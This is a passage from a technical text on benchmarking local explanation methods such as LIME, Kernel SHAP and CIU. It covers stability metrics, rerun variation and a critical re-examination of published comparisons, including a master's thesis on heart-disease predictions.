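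If the original input was (1, 1, 1) and one feature rose to 1.1, the explanations above have a relative input stability of 3.7, regardless of the scores' units. However, dividing by each score gives tiny scores a lot of weight. If the third feature's score had instead gone from 0.001 to 0.011, the Lipschitz ratio would barely change, from 1.41 to 1.42, but relative input stability would rise from 3.7 to 100. Testers who use relative input stability should check whether a feature that hardly matters is producing the result.

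Both metrics usually rely on artificial neighbours. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also compare each explanation with those of the nearest real cases, which avoids impossible inputs. In sparse data, though, the nearest real case may be too far away to expect a similar explanation.

### Where the variation comes from

LIME draws new altered cases on every run, and its coefficients vary more when fewer of those cases affect the fit. A narrow kernel can therefore make LIME unstable even when it draws many cases. If only 50 of 5,000 altered cases are close enough to get substantial weight, the coefficients vary about ten times as much as if all 5,000 counted equally. A wider kernel makes the coefficients more stable but the explanation less local.

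Extra features also make LIME less stable, because the same number of samples has to cover more possibilities. On records of a loan process, Velmurugan and colleagues found that LIME's top-ten agreement fell from 0.57 to 0.24 when they replaced summary features with separate features for each step. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's stability fell as the recorded processes grew longer, and the correlation was stronger for a neural network (−0.66) than for XGBoost (−0.16).

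Several variants of LIME target these causes. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list DLIME, which uses clusters of real data instead of random draws; S-LIME, which adjusts the number of altered cases as it runs; and GLIME, which changes how LIME samples. BayLIME adds prior beliefs about the coefficients, so wrong beliefs can bias it. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against the surrogate's fit. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts such variants by the part of LIME they modify and the problem they address.

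Kernel SHAP has two sources of randomness, the feature sets it samples and the background rows it uses to fill in missing features. With few features it can evaluate every set, but its results still depend on the background rows. Ana's income has a Shapley value of −0.40 or −0.50 when the background is a single high-income applicant, depending on that applicant's debt, and 0 when it is a single low-income applicant. The average over all applicants is the −0.225 calculated earlier, compared with −0.175 for debt.

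The gap between income and debt is 0.05, but its standard deviation over single background rows is 0.32. When the gap is averaged over 100 random rows, its standard deviation falls to 0.032, so about 6% of runs would rank debt above income. With 1,000 rows, this would almost never happen.

For models made of decision trees, SHAP's TreeExplainer avoids random draws by following the branches of each tree. With a fixed model and background, it gives the same answer every time. This probably explains why SHAP got a perfect 1.00 in all of Velmurugan and colleagues' tests, which used XGBoost. An exact algorithm removes the sampling noise, but someone still has to choose the background, and retraining can still change the trees. (CIU is also exactly repeatable when the output only rises or only falls with each feature.)

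### Constant explanations and sharp thresholds

A program that gave every applicant the same scores would have a standard deviation of 0 and a Lipschitz ratio of 0, which is the best possible value for each. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) tested two such fake methods on 50 photographs. Each returned the same map for every photograph, and both beat all seven real methods on the Lipschitz ratio.

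Sharp thresholds cause the opposite error. Suppose two applicants each owe £4,000, but one earns £34,900 and the other £35,100. The bank's model gives them scores of 0.60 and 0.90. Their exact Shapley values for income and debt are (−0.175, 0.175) and (0.175, 0.125), which are 0.35 apart. With income in thousands of pounds, the Lipschitz ratio is 1.8. If their incomes were only £2 apart, on either side of the same threshold, the ratio would be 177, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Both explanations are correct, since a low income lowered one score and a high income raised the other.

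OpenXAI's rule of comparing only cases with the same predicted class doesn't exclude this pair, because the bank accepts both applicants. Relative input stability is about 350. Relative output stability is only 4.0, because it divides by the relative change in the model's output, which rose by half.

Xu-Darme and colleagues propose another remedy. They treat each explanation as a set of slopes and use it to predict the model's output halfway between the two inputs. The score is the difference between the two predictions divided by the distance between the inputs, so 0 is perfect. Suppose the model is $f=5x$, the inputs are 0 and 0.1, and a constant explainer reports a slope of 1. Starting from the outputs of 0 and 0.5, the predictions for the midpoint are 0.05 and 0.45, which gives a score of 4. On the photographs, the two fake methods scored 3.70 and 0.61, worse than all the real methods,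 which averaged between 0.00 and 0.59.

The new metric also handles bends in the model's output. For $f=|x|$, the slope changes from −1 to 1 at zero, but explanations at −0.1 and 0.1 both correctly predict an output of 0 in the middle. But the metric doesn't handle jumps. On either side of £35,000 the slope is 0, so the two predictions stay at 0.60 and 0.90 as the applicants get closer, and the score again grows without limit. The output of a tree-based model changes only in such jumps, so this metric suits smooth neural networks better.

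For tabular data, a tester can include a constant explainer as a control and rank only the methods that reach a minimum fidelity. When an explanation changes a lot, the tester then needs to check whether the model's output also changed.

### SHAP usually repeats better than LIME

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compares explanations of a 12-feature random forest's predictions for 120 people from the Adult income data. Patel ran Kernel SHAP three times and LIME five times for each person. The table compares the results with those of four other experiments. The last two experiments change the input slightly, so their results combine rerun noise with sensitivity to the input.

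| Experiment | What the score measures | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velmurugan and colleagues, 10 runs per case | Agreement of the top ten features | 1.00 | 0.20 to 0.81 |
| Patel | Median rank correlation between runs | 0.997 | 0.944 |
| Conti and colleagues, 50 runs on each of 50 cases, random forest | Share of cases with a $k$ at least as high as the other method's | 0.74 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.36 |
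| Ralinirina and colleagues, 10 noisy inputs per case, random forest | Similarity after adding noise | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| Pereira and colleagues, 20 noisy inputs per case | Average change in the explanation (lower is better) | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

SHAP beats LIME in the first four comparisons, but the two were not always tested on equal terms. Patel ran the model 60,000 times for Kernel SHAP (1,500 feature sets with 40 background rows each) and 5,000 times for LIME. Ralinirina and colleagues computed their SHAP score with the exact tree algorithm. On their neural network, where SHAP had to sample, LIME did slightly better.

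Conti and colleagues also tested DiCE, which derives feature scores from counterfactual examples. Its rankings were less stable than LIME's on all four datasets, and they were close to random on the dataset for predicting mobile-phone prices.

Pereira and colleagues found the reverse order, with LIME more stable than Kernel SHAP, probably because of the settings they used. Kernel SHAP had only about two samples per feature on average. LIME had no more, but its kernel was very narrow and its fidelity was low, so its stability may partly resemble that of an explainer that always returns the same explanation.

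In their sensitivity scores for the most accurate band of models, LIME's average change is 0.374 but its maximum change is 0.344. A maximum can't be smaller than the average of the same numbers, so the two metrics must have used different random inputs or settings. Differences of about 0.03 between methods would therefore mean little.

### When the size is stable but the ranking isn't

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per case, each time with a different set of 100 background rows. Their largest credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, has 45,000 borrowers and ten features. For a neural network called FT-Transformer, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons between two runs, and the top feature differed in 43%. This variation came from the choice of background rows, because ten features are few enough for Kernel SHAP to try every combination of them. With 1,600 background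 rows, the top three still differed in 19% of comparisons.

None of these runs seemed to disagree when measured by the distance between their scores. The two measures gave different results partly because of their thresholds. Any change in the top three features counted as a disagreement, but the formula for the distance threshold gives about 0.125 for ten features, nearly a third of the total score the researchers assumed. Few borrowers in this dataset default, so the feature scores are small, and small changes can reorder them without coming near that threshold.

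High confidence didn't guarantee stability either. On this dataset, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

CTE ("compress then explain") picks background rows that together resemble the whole dataset, but it reduced changes in the leading feature only from 43% to 32%. K-Means replaces the data with 100 typical applicants and made repeated runs much more alike. For a decision tree, however, the top three features under K-Means differed from those under the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows. Someone who looked only at repeated runs would choose K-Means, even though its explanations use a different comparison group.

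Patel found the opposite pattern, with stable rankings but changing scores. The model received the midpoint of an age band instead of each person's exact age. With three to ten bands of equal width or equal population, the median rank correlation with the original explanation never fell below 0.979. But the SHAP score for age changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between repeated runs. A benchmark that reports only ranks or only score sizes can miss instability in the other.

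Comparing the change with the noise between repeated runs also shows whether a user could detect it. LIME's age score moved in all six versions of the test, but the movement exceeded LIME's noise in only two. Without that comparison, all six would have looked like effects of the bands. Patel used the same random draws before and after the change, so the four small movements may still be real, but a user comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't detect them.

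### After retraining

Hwang and colleagues separated the model's contribution from the method's by first changing the training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then changing those settings while keeping the training seed fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, while the explainer caused more on the two with about 45,000. Small datasets leave more room for equally good models that use different features.

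*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared how much feature scores varied across five training seeds and across five explainer seeds for models that predict students' results. The scores varied much more between models than between explainer runs, so a perfectly repeatable explainer would have removed only a small part of the variation.

The differences can be large even when accuracy is almost the same. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue, varying how strongly training penalised large coefficients. The strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by 0.21 percentage points. The gene HMGCS2 ranked in the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits for the strongly penalised models and in none for the weakly penalised ones.

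Averaging explanations over different models doesn't solve this problem, because the result can be true of none of them. When Bensmail refitted a published workflow on 20 resamples of its data and averaged the explanations, the closest single model's list contained only 23 of the average's top 50 genes, and no gene appeared in all 20 lists. Averaging several runs on one model does give a better estimate of that model's explanation.

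*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) treats switching to another type of model as a source of disagreement separate from retraining the same type. A bank that replaces a neural network with an equally accurate tree model may therefore have to give applicants different advice about what to change.

### Choosing the number of runs

Five runs are often too few to find occasional changes. If a method ranks a different feature first in one run out of five, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will show the change. A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a change that happens in one run out of ten.

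The number also depends on how close the features are. A practical procedure is:

1. Fix the model and the settings, and draw a random sample of cases.
2. Run the method ten times on each case, with new random draws for everything the method samples, including background rows.
3. For two features whose order matters, calculate the average gap $g$ between their scores and the standard deviation $s$ of that gap over the runs.
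4. If users will see an average of $R$ runs, choose $R\ge 4s^2/g^2$, which makes the gap at least twice its standard error.
5. If this takes too many runs, report the two features as tied.

With 100 background rows, Ana's income and debt have a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.032, so step 4 gives 1.6, which rounds up to two runs. If the gap were 0.01, the tester would need 41 runs. When $g$ comes from only ten runs, the tester should check the answer with new runs.

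More runs improve the average but don't make a single run more reliable. The benchmark should therefore report the spread of single runs if the bank's software will run SHAP once per applicant, or compare averages of ten runs if the software will average ten. Repeated runs can take a long time. One run over 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so a tester may learn more from 30 runs on 100 cases than from one run on 3,000.

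For individual cases, a table can show the spread. Hwang and colleagues give this one for an applicant whom the model rated a bad credit risk with 94% probability:

| Feature | Median score | Range over five runs | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 |
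| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 1 |

No feature ranked in the top three every time. Existing credits had the lowest median score but nearly the highest single score. The bank could truthfully tell this applicant that several features counted against them, but not which one mattered most.

For a whole benchmark, the tester can report the median case and the worst tenth of cases, since an average can look stable even when a few applicants' explanations change on every run. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole cases, as Patel does. Five runs make ten pairs, but those pairs share the same five explanations, so treating them as ten independent results would make the intervals too narrow.

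## A full benchmark run: nine methods on heart-disease predictions

For a master's thesis in biomedical engineering in 2022, Canha followed all of these steps, from listing properties to choosing a preferred method. Canha compared nine explanation methods on predictions of heart disease and concluded that CIU covered the properties best. Canha discloses in a ten-page summary that Kary Främling, who invented CIU, supervised the thesis. Canha scored several properties by judgement, which leaves more room for a preference to affect the result than measurement does. Främling's role is no reason to doubt the measured numbers, and the code is public.

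### Sixty properties merged into ten

Canha found 60 properties in surveys of explainable AI, many of them overlapping, and merged them into ten.

| Property | What Canha checked | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Whether the method explains single cases or the whole model, and which models and data it handles | Judgement |
| Structure and speed | Format and clarity of the explanation; run time | Judgement, with measured run times |
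| Selectivity | How many features the explanation needs; whether users can set that number | Number and judgement |
| Contrastivity | Whether the explanation makes a comparison; how much it changes when the prediction changes | Judgement and number |
| Interactivity | Whether users can explore the explanation | Judgement |
| Fidelity | Whether a surrogate or rule agrees with the model | Number |
| Faithfulness | What happens when the top features are removed; whether the explanation matches a readable model | Number, partly shown only in plots |
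| Truthfulness | Whether methods agree with each other, and whether models do | Judgement |
| Stability | Variation between repeated runs and between similar patients | Number |
| Certainty | Whether the explanation comes with a measure of uncertainty | Judgement |

Canha uses "fidelity" for a surrogate's agreement with the model's outputs, and "faithfulness" for how well the explanation reflects the way the model decides.

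The data were public patient records with 11 features, including age, type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of an electrocardiogram during exercise. Canha trained three models on 527 patients and tested them on another 175. Logistic regression was right for 82% of the test patients, a random forest for 83%, and a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between patients with and without heart disease, for 85%. The best model was right for only about five more patients than the worst. Each model missed roughly one in five of the patients who had heart disease.

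The nine methods were partial dependence plots, individual conditional expectation plots, permutation importance, LIME, Anchors, sampled Shapley values, Kernel SHAP, counterfactual examples and CIU. Canha illustrated them on patient A, a 57-year-old with heart disease. All three models classified this patient correctly, with probabilities between 0.85 and 0.90.

### Full marks for fidelity without a test

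Canha measured fidelity only for LIME and Anchors, using 100 random training patients. LIME's score, called surrogate agreement, is the smaller of the model's output and the surrogate's output for the patient being explained, divided by the larger. For Anchors, Canha used the precision and coverage of the rules.

| Model | LIME: surrogate agreement | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
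| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| SVM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

Surrogate agreement can give different scores to errors of the same size. If the model gives a 0.02 probability of disease and the surrogate gives 0.04, the score is 0.50. If the same outputs are expressed as probabilities of being healthy, they become 0.98 and 0.96, and the score is 0.98.

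Precision counts matching predictions, so it isn't comparable with LIME's ratio. Canha still ranked LIME above Anchors, arguing that the rules had low coverage. But the rules applied to more than a third of cases, whereas the average coverage that Ribeiro and colleagues reported for Anchors on tabular data was at most 29%.

The other main problem is that Canha gave CIU, counterfactuals, permutation importance and both kinds of plot a fidelity of 100% because they don't use a surrogate. Lacking a surrogate rules out only one source of error, and a program that always answered "age" would also get 100% by this rule.

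Partial dependence plots shouldn't get full marks for fidelity, because they can hide a feature's effect, as Canha's own results show. For the SVM, the plot of resting blood pressure was almost flat, as though the feature didn't matter. The curves for individual patients showed that it did matter, in different ways for different people, and Canha concluded that the averaged plot was a poor summary.

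SHAP got no score, because Canha thought that none could be calculated. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* defines one that works for both LIME and SHAP. Local concordance is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-|f(x)-g(x)|\bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output and $g(x)$ is the output that the explanation implies when it keeps only the features shown to the user. SHAP always scores 1 if it shows every feature, but it can score less when the explanation is shortened.

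For patient A and the random forest, the Kernel SHAP values add up to 0.40 and the output is 0.85, so the baseline is about 0.45. The three values largest in magnitude are 0.19 for the slope, 0.10 for chest pain brought on by exercise, and −0.06 for the type of chest pain. Adding them to the baseline gives an output of 0.68 and a concordance of 0.83.

### The altered patient

Canha next changed some of patient A's values so that each model predicted no heart disease. For the random forest, the predicted probability of disease fell from 0.85 to 0.40. LIME's surrogate agreement for this patient was only 0.44, which means its surrogate still predicted disease, with a probability of about 0.91. LIME's own measure of fit looked reasonable, so a doctor would have had little warning. Anchors also produced a poor rule, but its stated precision of 0.27 made that obvious.

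This is one of the thesis's most useful results. A surrogate's average fit over many altered cases can look acceptable even when the surrogate is badly wrong about the patient being explained. Software should therefore print the surrogate's prediction for that patient next to the model's.

Canha also used the altered patients to score contrastivity. The metric, target sensitivity, is the Euclidean distance between the explanations before and after the change, and Canha counted a larger distance as better.

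| Model | LIME | Sampled Shapley | Kernel SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| SVM | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

(For Anchors, the score is the share of the original rule's features that remain in the new rule, so lower is better. It was 0 for all three models.)

Each score comes from a single patient. A larger distance isn't always better. In the random-forest row, for example, LIME beats Kernel SHAP even though LIME's surrogate predicted the wrong class.

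CIU's 0.62 comes from an unusual case. The altered patient was at a local minimum of the random forest, where changing any single feature could not lower the predicted risk. Every feature therefore had a contextual utility (CU) of 0, and no contextual influence was positive. The Shapley values were all close to zero. Canha found this unexpected, but small values are plausible because the altered patient's output of 0.40 is only about 0.05 below the baseline of 0.45. CIU and SHAP may both have been right by their own definitions, and CIU scored higher because its values changed more.

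CIU's plots did help here, because they showed the local minimum directly. Canha credits CIU for this, but an individual conditional expectation plot for the same patient would show the same curves.

### Plots in place of scores

Neither the summary nor the full thesis includes scores for the deletion and retraining tests. Canha explains that the results were very similar and shows one plot for each test, using the random forest for retraining and the SVM for deletion. In both plots, every method did better than a random order of features. This is weak evidence for choosing between methods, since a random order is easy to beat. Canha's code can calculate how far each method beats the random order, so the missing scores should be easy to produce.

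The retraining test also favours permutation importance. Canha removed a feature by shuffling its column and then measured the loss of accuracy, which is close to how permutation importance ranks features. Canha acknowledges the similarity and advises caution.

Canha relied more on a white-box check with a known formula. The formula was the average grade from the earlier three-course example, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and marks of 0, 0.9 and 0.5.

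| Course | LIME | Sampled Shapley | Kernel SHAP | Contextual influence | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Third | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Contextual importance (CI) recovers the weights exactly, which Canha counts in CIU's favour. Kernel SHAP recovers the influences just as exactly. The check therefore confirms that each method correctly calculates the quantity it defines, and it favours CIU only if the weights are the right answer. CIU also had an easier task because it was applied directly to the formula, while the other methods explained a model trained on examples of it.

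Canha then averaged the results over 1,000 students. CI was the same for every student, but the sizes of the Shapley values varied widely. For the third course, their rescaled average was 0.47 with a spread of 0.20. Influence is supposed to vary with the student's mark, though Canha presents this spread as a weakness.

### SHAP with 100 samples

Canha measured stability by running each method 50 times on the same patient. A second test compared each patient with up to ten similar ones, leaving out any whose predicted probability differed by 0.1 or more. This sensibly avoids penalizing a method when the model itself treats two patients differently. Lower scores are better in both tests.

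| Test | Model | LIME | Sampled Shapley | Kernel SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Repeated runs | Random forest | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Repeated runs | SVM | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Similar patients | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Similar patients | Random forest | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
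| Similar patients | SVM | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Repeated runs changed CIU's results far less than those of the other three methods. Across similar patients, Kernel SHAP is as stable as CIU on the random forest and slightly more stable on the SVM. The summary includes only the results from repeated runs.

Kernel SHAP probably varied between runs because Canha limited it to 100 samples, both to save time and to match CIU and the sampled Shapley values. According to the SHAP documentation, the default is twice the number of features plus 2,048, or 2,070 for this dataset. That would have covered all $2^{11}=2{,}048$ sets of the 11 features. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* notes that SHAP starts sampling feature sets only above 11 features. With the default and a fixed set of background patients, repeated runs should have given identical results, and Kernel SHAP would have tied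 with CIU or beaten it.

Using 100 samples for both methods did not make the comparison equal. Kernel SHAP's samples covered about 5% of the possible feature sets, while CIU drew 100 samples for each numerical feature, which is enough to trace each curve closely. The low limit may also have affected SHAP's results by triggering feature selection, which its automatic setting at the time applied whenever it had covered less than 20% of the sets. This step can give different results when the sampled sets change.

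### Properties scored by judgement

To measure selectivity, Canha counted how many features an explanation needed to come within 10% of the full one. CIU needed seven, nine and eight of the 11 features for the three models, compared with six, seven and seven for Kernel SHAP. Anchors needed only two conditions on average. CIU was among the least selective methods by this measure, but Canha gave more weight to whether users could choose the number of features, and preferred LIME and CIU for that reason. This is a difference between software packages, since anyone can shorten a SHAP explanation by keeping only its largest values.

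Structure has the same problem. LIME, Kernel SHAP and CIU got the best marks for distinguishing positive from negative effects, partly because their packages coloured the bars. CIU also got the best mark for format because its package could produce bars, curves and text. These marks are useful for choosing software, but a programmer could add most of these features to any of the methods.

Canha assumed that a method with high scores on the other properties would almost certainly do well on truthfulness too, so any mistake in those scores could count twice. The main evidence was that the methods mostly agreed on the leading features, though they didn't always agree on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For patient A and logistic regression, the type of chest pain had a Kernel SHAP value of −0.04 and a contextual influence of +0.05. Its CU was 0.70, above CIU's neutral point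 of 0.5 but apparently below what is typical for these patients. A disagreement like this comes from the methods' different baselines, so it doesn't show that either explanation is untrue.

Canha also preferred CIU for truthfulness because it can vary groups of features together, but did not test any groups. Canha further argued, also without an experiment, that a model's biases can be hidden from LIME and SHAP but not from CIU, because users can see how CIU's numbers are calculated. But CIU also relies on artificial inputs, so a model built to behave differently on such inputs might make its explanations misleading too.

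On certainty, LIME reports its fit, Anchors reports precision and coverage, and the software for sampled Shapley values reports their variance. CIU reports no uncertainty. Canha argued that readers can check CIU's values on a plot, but a plot drawn from 100 samples doesn't show whether the output goes higher or lower between those samples.

No method did well on interactivity. None came with a demonstration that people could use without writing code, although LIME's package had a tool for exploring text models.

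### What holds up

Canha set no weights and calculated no total, so the overall verdict depends on how one counts these preferences. The evidence supports some narrower conclusions:

- CIU gave more repeatable results than LIME or sampled Shapley values. Its lead over Kernel SHAP probably would not survive a fair setting.
- CIU was five to eight times as fast as sampled Shapley values when calculating global scores for the 527 training patients, taking 42 to 73 seconds against 334 to 366. Kernel SHAP took up to 1,628 seconds, but Canha had to run it in a separate, slower software environment.
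- CIU can explain a new patient without access to other patients' records, as long as someone supplies the range of each feature. Kernel SHAP needs background records. Canha adds that it needs access to the model as well, but the SHAP documentation asks only for a function that returns the model's outputs.
- LIME can be badly wrong where the model's output changes abruptly.

The evidence does not support the claim that CIU outperforms the other methods overall. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods*, the later journal version, doesn't settle this because it applies the framework only to LIME and SHAP.

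### Repairing the run

Someone could repeat the study with the same data and models and fix most of these problems:

1. Choose the deciding metric for each property in advance, and ask people with no stake in any method to make the judgements.
2. Run Kernel SHAP on all 2,048 feature sets with fixed background patients. A notebook from the SHAP project confirms that the calculation is exact when there are few features. Since version 0.47.0, the software keeps only ten features by default, so a tester with 11 must change that setting too.
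3. To keep everything in R, use the package that Mayer describes in *Kernel SHAP*, which calculates exact values for up to 14 features. This would also make the run times easier to compare.
4. Replace the automatic 100% for fidelity with measurements. For CIU, try new values of each feature and count how often the output leaves the range that CIU found.
5. Print the deletion and retraining scores for all three models, with the random order alongside.
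6. Measure target sensitivity on at least 100 patients, and compare each method's change with its own variation between repeated runs.
7. Repeat CIU with new random samples and report the spread of each CI, which would give it the uncertainty measure it lacks.

The extra computing is modest. Kernel SHAP took one or two seconds per patient with 100 samples, so covering every feature set should take roughly 20 to 40 seconds per patient, or about an hour or less per model for 100 patients.

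## Contextual importance and utility tested against LIME and Shapley values

Canha's heart-disease study, which Främling supervised, is one of several comparisons that favour CIU. Främling published two more on tabular data, one with colleagues in 2021 and one alone in 2023, and both conclude that CIU explains more than LIME and Shapley values do. Both use small, familiar examples, so a reader can recalculate many of the results, and doing so supports only some of the conclusions.

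### Three cases and two criteria

In 2021, Främling and colleagues explained one case from each of three well-known datasets: an iris flower, a neighbourhood from the Boston house-price data, and a Titanic passenger. They judged each explanation on two criteria, with no numerical threshold for either. The first is that the total influence agrees with the output, so a high output should come with mostly positive influences. The second is that the explanation matches the model's observed behaviour.

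| Case and criterion | CIU | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris: agrees with output | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Iris: matches behaviour (petal length) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Boston: agrees with output | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Boston: matches behaviour | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Titanic: agrees with output | Pass | Doubtful | No verdict |
| Titanic: matches behaviour | No verdict | Fail | No verdict |

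The flower was a versicolor, and a random forest gave that species a probability of 1 and the other two 0. LIME still counted the petal width of 1.3 cm in favour of setosa, probably because it grouped all widths from 0.3 to 1.3 cm together. Setosa petals are at most 0.6 cm wide, so much of that range does suggest setosa, but 1.3 cm does not. LIME also failed by its own measure of fit, which was below 0.1 for all three species, so its surrogate accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the forest's output.

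The conclusion about the Boston example is harder to accept. The model predicted a price of $49,710 for the neighbourhood, against an average of $22,530. LIME ranked a yes-or-no variable for bordering the Charles River first, which Främling and colleagues call a clear error. Readers can't check this claim because the paper shows the model's curves for only three of the 13 features, and the river variable is not one of them.

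They also object that LIME gave the number of rooms a high positive influence, because 6.7 rooms is "only an average value". That value is near the middle of the possible range, but LIME's label shows that it is above 6.62, the dataset's upper quartile, so the neighbourhood has more rooms per home than three-quarters of the others. Their complaint about crime is stronger. LIME gave the crime rate a negative influence, but the prediction was already close to the $50,000 maximum in the data, so less crime could hardly have raised it.

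The model gave the Titanic passenger, an eight-year-old boy in first class, a 61% chance of survival. About 32% of the people aboard survived, so his Shapley values should add up to roughly +0.29. Nearly all of them were positive, as one would expect. Främling and colleagues thought this questionable for such a middling probability, but calling 61% middling assumes that 50% is neutral.

### A criterion that CIU cannot fail

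Shapley values failed the second criterion on the Titanic data because they seemed to overestimate the effect of the boy's age. Främling and colleagues judged this from curves that show the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. They accurately label these curves "CIU ground truth", since both of CIU's numbers, contextual importance (CI) and contextual utility (CU), can be read directly from them. CIU passed for that reason, and could have failed only if its software had missed a peak or a trough.

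Shapley values also depend on what happens when several features change together, which these curves don't show. At the bank that requires both high income and low debt, an applicant with neither has two flat curves, so this criterion would count the Shapley values of −0.125 as mistakes.

The same paper defines the truth separately for each method. Its definition for Shapley values allows them to be wrong only when sampling is insufficient, and the Titanic curves provide no information about sampling.

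### Recovering known weights

For the 2023 comparison, Främling repeated each calculation 50 times on four models. The simplest was a linear function whose inputs all run from 0 to 1:

$$f(x)=0.4x_1+0.3x_2+0.2x_3+0.1x_4$$

He compared three global scores: permutation importance, the average CI, and the average size of the Shapley values. He rescaled the permutation importance and Shapley scores to each sum to 1.

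| Feature | Permutation importance | CI | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0 | 0.40 ± 0.05 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |
| $x_3$ | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| $x_4$ | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |

CI gets the weights exactly right because the function is linear and CIU's sampling always includes each feature's lowest and highest values, where a linear function reaches its extremes. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.4, whatever the other inputs are, and the whole output range is 1, so the CI is 0.4. The random samples in between never change this result, so all 50 runs give the same value.

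The match also depends on the inputs having the same scale. If $x_1$ ran from 0 to 10, its CI would be 4/4.6, or 0.87, although its coefficient would still be 0.4. The higher CI is a reasonable measure of importance, since $x_1$ could now move the output much further.

Shapley values recover the weights differently. Each value is a feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average. Every feature here has the same average distance, so the distances cancel in the rescaling. They would not cancel if some features were more spread out than others.

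For an individual explanation, Främling chose the point where all four inputs are 0.5. Every input is then at its average, so every exact Shapley value and every contextual influence is zero. The sampled Shapley values and LIME's scores scattered around zero and changed sign from run to run, while CI still gave 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. He says he chose such points because they show the difference between importance and influence most clearly.

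They are poorly suited to testing stability, though. With 100 random draws, the estimated Shapley value of $x_1$ has a standard deviation of about 0.012. At $x_1=0.5$, the estimate is only sampling noise. At $x_1=1$, the exact value is 0.2, about 16 times the standard deviation, so the estimate's sign would almost never change.

### Opposite signs for the same feature

The second function is a sum of four curves:

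$$f(x)=0.7\,g(x_1)+0.3\,g(x_2)+x_3^2+h(x_4)$$

Here $g(t)=t\sin 10t$, which is a wave that grows with $t$, and $h(t)=t^2(2t^2-1.5)$, which dips before it rises.

Främling trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, to imitate the formula, and the fit was almost perfect ($R^2=0.992$). He then explained the model's output at the point (0.63, 0.63, 0.59, 0.81), which is again fairly close to the average. The table shows his averages over 50 runs next to two columns calculated directly from the formula.

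| Feature | CI | Contextual influence | Shapley, average | Shapley, exact | LIME, average | Present quarter minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.300 | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.035 | −0.049 | −0.047 |
| $x_2$ | 0.128 | −0.011 | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.021 | −0.020 |
| $x_3$ | 0.321 | −0.049 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| $x_4$ | 0.251 | −0.075 | −0.040 | −0.041 | 0.216 | 0.219 |

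The CIs are within 0.001 of the formula's values. The Shapley estimates are within 0.005 of the exact values, so they were noisy but not biased. LIME gives $x_4$ a large positive score where the other two methods give negative ones, because by default its R version divides each feature into quarters and scores the quarter that contains the case. LIME's scores closely follow the last column, which is the average output in that quarter minus the average elsewhere.

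All three methods are right about $x_4$ by their own definitions. When $x_4$ is 0.81, it contributes −0.12 to the sum. This is low in its possible range of −0.28 to 0.50, so the contextual influence is negative. It is also slightly below the average contribution of −0.08, so the Shapley value is slightly negative. LIME's score is positive because values of $x_4$ above 0.75 give higher outputs on average than values below it. That score would be the most misleading for someone asking about 0.81 itself, because most of the increase comes from values above 0.87.

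That late rise also explains the main disagreement in the global scores. CI gives $x_4$ 25.2% of the total importance, compared with 20.1% for permutation importance and 19.6% for Shapley values. The output changes very little over most of $x_4$'s range. CI counts the full rise at the end no matter how few cases fall there, while the other two methods average over the data.

### Noise and running time

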